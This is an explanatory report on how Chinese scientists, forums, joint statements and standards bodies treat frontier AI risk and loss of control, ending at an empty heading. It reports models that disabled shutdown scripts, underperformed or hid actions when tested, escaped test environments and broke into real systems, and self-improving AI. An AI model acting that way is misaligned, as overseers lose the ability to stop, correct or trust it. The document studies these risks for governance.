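Zhang Bo helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s and now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua. In a 2022 speech, before the release of ChatGPT, he said that researchers used to expect to lose control of AI only when machines approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He was talking about neural networks that are unreliable and hard to explain, and about deepfake fraud. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons.

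Zhang wants laws and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse, and rigorous testing and supervision at every stage to prevent accidents. But he thinks machines cannot become intelligent if they completely obey human control, so developers must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". He expects people to lose control of any machines that surpass human intelligence, and he wants governments to restrict such systems. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the subject, though he has done so consistently for years.

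Zhang and the 2021 paper both describe the worst outcome as a machine that gains consciousness. Many Western safety researchers would say that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness, and so would Zhong Yan, who explained OpenAI's escaped models in the Party press without assuming they were malicious. logogram thinks that Zhang uses the word loosely, for an AI that has lasting goals, understands its own situation and can plan. The choice of word still matters, because Yang Jianlei's claim that AI has no consciousness is reassuring if the danger depends on consciousness but irrelevant if it depends on goals and planning.

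### Development first

Chinese opinion on the pause letter was divided in the spring of 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* described support from several specialists in mainland China and Hong Kong, who thought progress was "too fast". That April, China Daily (2023) carried the opposing argument that Chinese companies were about two years behind OpenAI's GPT-4, so it was "too early to worry about the risks" and China should build its own large model first.

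That argument held only while the gap lasted. By the time American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese critics had turned to the executives' motives. Analysts in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) noted that the executives' companies were buying more computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. They concluded that the executives wanted to protect their market dominance. The analysts may be right about the motives, but the danger could still be real, since a company can profit from a true warning.

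A fuller answer came from a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, hosted by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had published essays. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Altman said OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also wanted a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

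"Development is paramount," Gao Wen told the forum. He said regulators should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" and should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. But he made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The exception is consistent with the warning in his 2021 paper. It is also the kind of specific red line that Qing Yuan had left out of *Qiushi* two weeks earlier.

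Gong Ke, who runs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gong also wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents. He asked China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

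Aviation is a stricter model than Gong's opposition to a slowdown might suggest. Regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Similar powers over frontier AI would give officials far more control over the pace of development than markets have. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, which works only if everyone else survives them. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* in November that finding flaws in a finished system and then fixing them was "becoming increasingly inadequate", because some models can already carry out attacks on their own and new weaknesses appear as models improve.

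Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, moderated the panel and sounded more worried. He warned that companies may not know in advance when one of their models will cross the limits they have set for it. This makes Gao's exception hard to apply. Developers train large models instead of designing them line by line, and often discover what a model can do only by testing it. If regulators can't tell beforehand which systems might exceed their design or change their goals, they must either restrict many harmless systems or wait until one has exceeded its design or changed its goals.

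Recursive self-improvement makes Gao's exception even harder to apply. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports that Xue said it was no longer a theoretical possibility and had already begun in the industry. In the English accounts, the whole panel makes a slightly weaker statement, that the industry is already dealing with it. Either way, the exception might cover some of the models that Amodei wants to slow down. The panellists seem to have agreed with the Americans more about the danger than about the remedy. According to DonanımHaber, Xue preferred stronger monitoring of models to a slower pace.

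Faisal and Free Press Journal both took their accounts from a South China Morning Post report of December 3. The account from China's state news agency Xinhua, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), summarised speeches about legal frameworks, university teaching and Hong Kong's role as a bridge to the world. It did not mention Gao, Gong or the argument about slowing down.

Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, combined the two positions at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2026. He set out four goals for AI, beginning with speed, and wanted people to move from anxiety about human-level AI towards "co-evolution" with machines. According to the organisers' Chinese-language summary, he also said that humanity must resolutely prevent AI from acquiring abilities beyond human control, and that this would take international cooperation. He seems to have seen no tension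 between speed and this demand.

### Scientists inside the companies

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave one of the most specific warnings from a Chinese company. He worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent in 2025. At a conference in Hong Kong in November 2026, he said that AI models would become capable enough at hacking, and soon at biology, that serious harm was entirely possible. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reports that he expected biology to be harder to control than hacking, because legitimate research and preparation for misuse can look much the same. The skills that help a chemist design a protein for a new drug could also help someone design a dangerous one.

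Yao said that Chinese companies, and any others that release open models, had to take these dangers seriously. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it or cut off a user who turns out to be making a weapon. He spoke a few days after Tencent released Hy4. Tencent had rated Hy4's biological abilities well below its own threshold for high risk, so his warning was about models he expects soon, possibly including Tencent's next one.

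Other company researchers worry about what AI agents might do. In January 2026 Tsinghua and the AI developer Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, with senior people from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that autonomous systems would need much stronger safety training than chatbots. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that chat was nearing its limits as a way of using AI. According to Global Neighbours' *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, his company had already turned to programming models and agents. The industry was moving towards the kind of system that Lin thought needed more safety training.

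Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a government-organised internet conference in Wuzhen in late 2025 that he was very optimistic about AI technology itself but expected it to be bad for society. According to Gizmodo, this was the first time anyone from DeepSeek had addressed the public since its founder met Xi that February.

Company safety staff are more likely to repeat the official formula. Wang Weiqiang, who leads the model safety team at the payments company Ant Group, told the South China Morning Post, "We govern through development, and develop through governance."

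### Human-level AI or superintelligence?

Foreign analysts often say that Chinese laboratories want useful AI, or at most human-level AI, and leave talk of superintelligence to Silicon Valley. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race between the two countries a powerful but misleading narrative, and contrasts China's long-term development goals with the American pursuit of superintelligence.

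The AI+ plan aims to spread AI through the economy, and Xi has told the industry to put practical application first. Some Chinese researchers reject the AI race altogether. Wang Peng, an expert at Tencent's research institute, argued in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* that once storytellers have set AI's direction, everyone else can only compete to move faster in that direction. In Cai (2025), *'Giving machines a heart'*, the scientist Zhu Songchun warned of "chaotic investment" and wanted China to look for breakthroughs in theory instead of following Western paths. But Zhu also leads an institute in Beijing dedicated to building human-level AI.

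Some leading Chinese scientists and executives expect AI to surpass people, and others treat it as a real prospect. Huang predicted in 2024 that within twenty years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and do it "orders of magnitude faster". Zeng and Zhang Bo both discuss machines that surpass people as a real possibility. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that human-level AI would be only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. By July 2026 the subject was respectable enough for Yang Qingfeng and colleagues to publish a Fudan University report on risk and ethics "in the age of superintelligence", with advisers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

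The Chinese government has organised its policy around applications, and most Chinese companies compete on them. A few laboratory leaders openly aim for more than applications, but it is much less clear how many of their colleagues share that aim.

### How typical are these views?

The Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public. In KPMG's 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Vivian Wang cites these figures in *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) and notes that other polls have found similar gaps.

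The question was too general to reveal what people think about catastrophe, since someone who likes driverless taxis and free chatbots could say yes while also fearing an engineered pandemic. Wang found that some of the optimism rests on trust in regulation. Parents told her they let their children use AI toys because the government would not allow the models to produce anything harmful. Public debate is also one-sided. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century.

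The KPMG figures don't measure the views of AI researchers as a group, and the scientists foreigners quote don't represent them well. Most are senior professors or heads of state-backed institutes. Yao, Zeng and Xue all help lead the CnAISDA network. logogram chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo because they were among the most vocal on safety, and MIRI's selection is no more balanced. The engineers who train China's best models rarely appear in such collections. Someone who read only these sources would probably overestimate how much the average Chinese researcher thinks about extinction.

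Politics also affects the sample. logogram suggests that Chinese experts can speak fairly freely until the leadership settles on a view, and then avoid contradicting it. In 2023, scholars who supported a pause were not contradicting the leadership. By December 2026 the Foreign Ministry had dismissed the American proposals for a slowdown as fearmongering, so a panellist in Hong Kong who agreed with Amodei would have had to contradict the government's stated position. Gao and Gong may well have believed everything they said, but the lack of dissent on that panel is weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists think than the divided response to the pause letter three years earlier.

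## What have Chinese and Western scientists signed together?

In March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, thirteen people from China signed a statement that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. This was more than two years before Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Four computer scientists had convened the first meeting in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

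Each meeting produced a joint statement. The counts below come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Venice count also includes Zhang Ya-Qin, who appears only on the organisers' other list.

| Meeting | Hosts | Signatories from China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Russell's research centre, the safety nonprofit FAR AI, the Ditchley Foundation | 4 | Registration, audits, shutdown procedures, a third of research budgets for safety |
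| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | 13 | Five red lines, market access tied to compliance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, the Berggruen Institute (a think tank) | 12 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai AI Lab, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | 15 | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, safe-by-design research |
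| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them | Joint defence against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

### What the first four statements asked for

The Oxford group met shortly before governments signed their own declaration at Bletchley Park. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the group's demands in full. The group wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would inspect developers. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. Developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments would fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least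 the same proportion.

Shutdown would be hardest for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies release and cannot recall. The signatories asked governments to work together to build the capacity to shut models down, but did not explain how this would work for copies that people had already downloaded.

In Beijing the group wrote down the red lines themselves. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

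- copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
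- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, since regulators would have to enforce them by testing. But "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are not defined numerically, and the signatories acknowledged that researchers still had to make the lines testable. The rule on self-improvement might also permit much of what Amodei wanted to slow down, because a company that approves its AI's research into better AI has given the explicit human approval the rule requires.

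The day after they finished the text, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR AI's own announcement. It does not name the officials or mention any promise from them.

The Venice statement dealt with how to tell whether a developer had complied. Signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model is approaching a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but a developer whose model exceeded them would need a "safety case", which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States would plan together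 for severe AI incidents and fund research into ways of checking one another's claims, including mechanisms built into AI chips.

No developer can yet produce a safety case of that standard for a frontier model because, as the signatories wrote, the science does not exist. Taken literally, the demand would stop the release of the most capable models. The Venice signatories seem to have compromised more readily on funding than on the principle. The version of the text in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine Noema, sets a funding target of a third of AI research and development, while the version on record with IDAIS asks only for "a significant fraction".

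In July 2025 the group's Shanghai signatories wrote that "some AI systems today" had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI identified that sentence as the main change from the group's earlier statements, which had described loss of control as a future problem. The signatories wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification for red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design instead of corrected afterwards. They included two officials of CAICT, the state academy that tests Chinese models.

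### London turns to human attackers

The statement the group wrote at the Royal Society in London on April 17–19, 2026, is mostly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in both languages. The signatories forecast that, on current trends, criminals, terrorists or lone individuals with minimal capacity will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They thought some damage was already likely and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They mention loss of control only near the end, as one of the later risks that the trouble in cybersecurity should warn us about.

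Advances in the technology explain part of this shift. The signatories pointed out that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Singapore Consensus, a joint research agenda from the same summer, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. If that is right, an ability that one American company limits to users who pass identity checks in spring 2026 could be available in a model anyone can download by spring 2027.

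Politics probably accounts for some of it too. Washington and Beijing each see the other as the danger, but neither wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals. The statement opens by asking states to recognise a "common threat" and says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It says almost nothing about attacks by states, which worried Chen Yixin five months later. The Chinese translation is narrower still. In English, "non-state actors" include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation, which would exclude a gang that hacks for an intelligence service. This may only be a translator's choice, but governments would have to settle the definition if they wanted to share intelligence about attackers.

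The requests are more practical than those of 2023. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They would write these thresholds into a "legal compact" rather than rely on promises. Defenders would get early access to powerful models so they could fix flaws first. Developers would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models, and DNA synthesis companies would have to screen orders.

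The forecast period ends in April 2027. After OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports. These incidents confirm that the capability exists, but not that amateurs have it, because the systems belonged to two of the world's best-equipped laboratories. They also fit London's categories badly, because each attack was itself a failure of control and no malicious person had ordered it.

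### Open letters

Open letters have attracted fewer prominent Chinese signatories than IDAIS, although signing one takes less effort than a three-day negotiation. Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter of March 2023. In May 2023, at least seven people from Chinese institutions or companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, on the risk of extinction from AI. They include Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and researchers at SenseTime and ByteDance.

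That statement committed its signers to nothing, so Altman and Amodei could sign it too. In September 2025, more than 200 people asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang signed, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, and Zeng endorsed the campaign on its website, *red lines*. Altman and Amodei did not sign, which *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) attributes to the call for binding rules. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

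The superintelligence statement of October 2025, organised by the American Future of Life Institute, went further than any IDAIS text. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". IDAIS would let a developer proceed after satisfying regulators and experts, and it has never made public consent a condition. The institute's announcement highlighted a retired American admiral, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan, a coalition that seems designed to move opinion in the West more than in China.

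### Joint research

Chinese companies have been more willing to help write a research agenda than to sign a list of demands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) followed a meeting in Singapore in May, the second of its kind. Casper and Mindermann coordinated more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions: Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Tse. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

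The first edition, in 2025, divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because prevention was visibly falling short. They want researchers to find tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and to check the systems companies use to have AI supervise other AI. They also say developers should retrain an open-weight model for harm before releasing it, to see the worst that others could do with it.

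That last priority would be expensive for Chinese developers if a regulator made it compulsory, but the document is a research agenda and does not bind them. Everyone took part in a personal capacity. The organisers argue that rivals can agree on what to research and share much of what they learn at "little to no competitive cost". That is plausible for a method of testing whether a model lies, but less so for cyber evaluations, because an attacker could use the results of a good hacking test to choose a model.

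The contributors describe their agenda as a complement to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a survey of the evidence, which Bengio chairs. The survey contains no demands of governments, so taking part in it commits a scientist to much less than signing an IDAIS statement does.

A report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 was the joint document most closely linked to the Chinese regulator, the CAC, which organises the conference. The conference is China's main forum on governing cyberspace. Zeng led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who had signed the Shanghai statement, and about 40 experts contributed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they warned of dangers to "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures under the UN, including powers to suspend risky experiments and halt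 the deployment of models. They objected that only a small group of countries takes part in testing frontier models across borders. China's political leaders showed little interest. Official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

### Which proposals caught on

The Shanghai AI Lab has adopted more of the IDAIS programme than any other Chinese body discussed here. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that combines red lines with early-warning indicators, much as the Venice signatories had proposed. The framework covers self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, which includes most of the Beijing list. The lab then tested 18 models against it. Two of the lab's researchers had signed in Venice, the lab co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, and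 Concordia AI's Tse signed there. The scientists deserve credit for following their own advice, but the framework is not evidence that they persuaded anyone else.

Some of the proposals also resemble government policy. The day after the Shanghai meeting ended, the World AI Conference released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It supports shared testing platforms with mutually recognised results, exchange of information about threats, emergency response and more money for safety research. The Venice statement included similar proposals for all four. Concordia AI's summary of the plan's safety provisions includes no compulsory shutdown, no red lines and no fixed share of research budgets. The conference issued the plan in its own name, and no ministry took public responsibility for carrying it out.

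It is hard to tell who influenced whom. Ambassador Zhang Jun asked for a "stop button" at the UN in July 2023, three months before the Oxford group proposed shutdown procedures. China's rules for registering public AI services also predate the Oxford meeting. A signatory could argue that the registry already meets one of the group's demands, but *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) notes that the regulations behind it generally target political and social risks.

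The budget demand has made the least progress. Signatories asked for a third in Oxford and Beijing, settled for "a significant fraction" in Venice, and gave no figure in London. Neither the action plan nor the voluntary commitments that Chinese companies updated in July 2025 mentions a share. London's request for a legal compact has also had a poor start in the United States. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that six leading companies there signed a White House accord in September 2026 with voluntary measures and no formal enforcement. The US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*), but many people besides the London signatories had been asking for one.

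### The same few names

Zeng signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and three of the five IDAIS statements, endorsed the call for red lines, and led the World Internet Conference report. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed all five IDAIS statements. A sceptic could fairly say that foreigners keep meeting the same few professors and wrongly assume that they speak for China.

The signatory lists support this only in part. Twenty-five people from China signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, and six of them signed three or more. The other 19 included Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot appears on those lists or among the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. This is a serious gap because these companies make some of China's most capable models.

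Defenders of the dialogues reply that the regular participants were chosen for their access. Xue advises the State Council, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how people in this circle helped to found CnAISDA. Before the 2025 World AI Conference, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed the Shanghai statement around the same time, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

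Two CAICT officials signed the Shanghai statement, but their academy apparently did not adopt their sense of urgency. Four months after they signed, it ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a "medium-low" priority because it thought the danger very severe but unlikely soon.

Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 and later helped bring about several arms control treaties. Years passed between the first Pugwash meeting and the first treaty, which is a good reason for patience, but the London signatories gave governments one year.

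Chinese scientists also write differently without foreign co-signers. In 2026, 16 scientific societies affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology issued their own initiative on governing AI. They asked for safe and responsible systems, but the passage Xinhua quoted opposed "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. A leading AI conference had just given them a grievance by refusing papers from some Chinese scholars because of American sanctions.

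## How have the warnings been written into standards and law?

Six months after the scientists in Beijing agreed on their red lines, the Chinese standards committee TC260 described some of the same dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 1.0 on September 9, 2024, and has published a new version every September since. It wrote the latest version under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Companies don't have to follow any of the three versions, and China's mandatory AI rules mostly cover other subjects.

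### Three versions of the Framework

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, republished the first version of TC260's framework in English as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The latest version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might one day copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control | The same, possibly after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Some models already deceive evaluators and break out of tests; AI shows signs of improving itself |
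| Misuse | Non-experts making nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons | Terrorists learning from AI how to build such weapons | Automated hacking, under a heading of its own |
| Open models | A way to secure the supply chain | A growing worry about abuse | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
| Advice to developers | Test regularly | Follow principles for trustworthy AI | Check safety during training; limit what agents can do |

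In 2024 the drafters listed a possible future loss of control among AI's ethical problems. In 2025 they added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained the principle as protection against AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival.

By September 2026 the drafters had examples. They wrote that a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, "actively deceive evaluators", hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text describes three kinds of incident that the industry had reported:

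- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working.
- Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some used flaws in the test environment to escape from it and broke into real systems outside, in order to raise their scores.

The box names no companies, but its last item closely matches OpenAI's July incident. The drafters concluded that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its safety test results harder to trust.

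Version 3.0 also changes where these problems appear. TC260 divides risks into faults in the technology itself, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society. AI escaping human control is still an example of a wider effect, but deception and unauthorised action now appear among the faults, alongside "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make up. This may be the most useful change in version 3.0, because engineers can test for a fault and try to fix it, whereas an ethical problem set in the distant future gives them nothing to work on now.

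The passage on recursive self-improvement is vaguer. In the preface, the drafters say AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. They propose no limit there. A later sentence asks for research into common norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but also makes innovation the "first priority".

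On misuse, version 3.0 is most specific about hacking. It warns that an attacker can now carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, or build and spread a cyber weapon that operates by itself. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples could all fail. Version 3.0 also describes attacks that no person intended, in which an agent given a legitimate task decides on its own to break into a system.

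Other parts of the list have little to do with mass harm. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), an analysis in a South Korean online newspaper, finds that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss, along with threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and pressure on carbon targets. The drafters also count foreign export controls as a fault in the technology, because these could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The list therefore treats both an American chip ban and a model that disables its own shutdown script as AI safety problems.

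### Open-weight models in the Framework

The first version treated open source mainly as a way for companies to share software and make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. Version 2.0 came out a year later, after DeepSeek had made open models a source of national pride. The Carnegie Endowment found growing concern in it about the abuse of such models.

Version 3.0 accurately describes the weaknesses of both closed and open models. The company behind a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot send a fix to every copy. Version 3.0 does not say which problem is worse. That suits China, because its leading companies mostly publish their models while their American rivals do not.

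The equal treatment may not last. Jamestown's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), which would treat riskier models more strictly. Version 3.0 already contains principles for grading AI risks, and OhmyNews says the scale has five levels.

### Guidance, not law

An appendix to version 3.0 of the Framework advises companies to give each AI agent an identity, allow it only the permissions it needs, have a person approve dangerous operations, and cancel its credentials when it is retired. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the Framework, described a system in which a company would assess itself, an outside body would verify the results, and regulators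 would carry out spot checks.

But a company that ignores all of this breaks no law. The Framework has no penalties and gives inspectors no right to enter a laboratory. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it "sets out recommendations", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao notes that the drafters ask developers to validate safety during training but give independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe the process, a right Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed in the United States.

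The drafters can add an alarming new risk every September, probably because doing so puts no burden on companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue further binding law since its generative AI rules, and instead uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence.

The Framework's provisions usually become firmer through technical standards. In May 2026 more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI has joined the working group that held the meeting, so at least one organisation concerned mainly with severe risks can comment on the drafts.

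Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, told state media that China urgently needed routine professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Without such tests, regulators today would have trouble proving that anyone had broken a strict rule about guardrails.

### What companies must do before launch

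The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of July 2023 are binding. As Zhao explains, a company's obligations depend mainly on whether it offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to complete a security assessment and file documents with the regulator before launch. After launch, it has to police content, protect users and label what the AI generates. The measures also cover how the company handles and annotates its training data, and regulators may inspect the data and the algorithms.

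That could give officials a good view into a model's development, but they mostly look for bad content. TC260's 2024 security requirements, which companies generally follow when they assess themselves, list 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The document also mentions severe risks but sets no test questions or pass marks for them.

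The measures also leave out AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The models in version 3.0's most worrying examples misbehaved in tests, often before release. The rules also seem not to cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for download, without running a chatbot or other service in China.

One newer regulation does cover research that has not become a product. On April 2, 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued final rules on AI ethics reviews. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a further expert review. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but MIIT dropped those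 words.

A committee could refuse to approve an experiment in which AI trains its own successor. Whether any committee will do so depends partly on reviewer standards that CAICT and another state institute are still planning. The committee also belongs to the organisation that wants to run the project, though the organisation may hire an outside centre instead. The final rules prevent the same centre from conducting both rounds of review.

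China can regulate AI quickly when officials agree on the harm. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. It issued the final version in April, and the rules took effect on July 15, 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parents' consent for users under 14. The CAC also weakened some duties that companies would have found hard to meet at scale, such as having a person take over a conversation when a user talks about suicide. As of July 2026, the CAC still had no rule against releasing a model that deceives its evaluators.

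### The clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's national legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

The AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law gives tasks to the state. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that the clause mainly signals policy and creates no new obligations for AI developers. It doesn't address the use of AI for cyberattacks, despite being in the country's main cybersecurity law. The revision still gives the CAC and other ministries a law to cite when they write detailed rules, which would be harder if only a voluntary framework mentioned AI safety.

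### Agents and the planned mandatory standard

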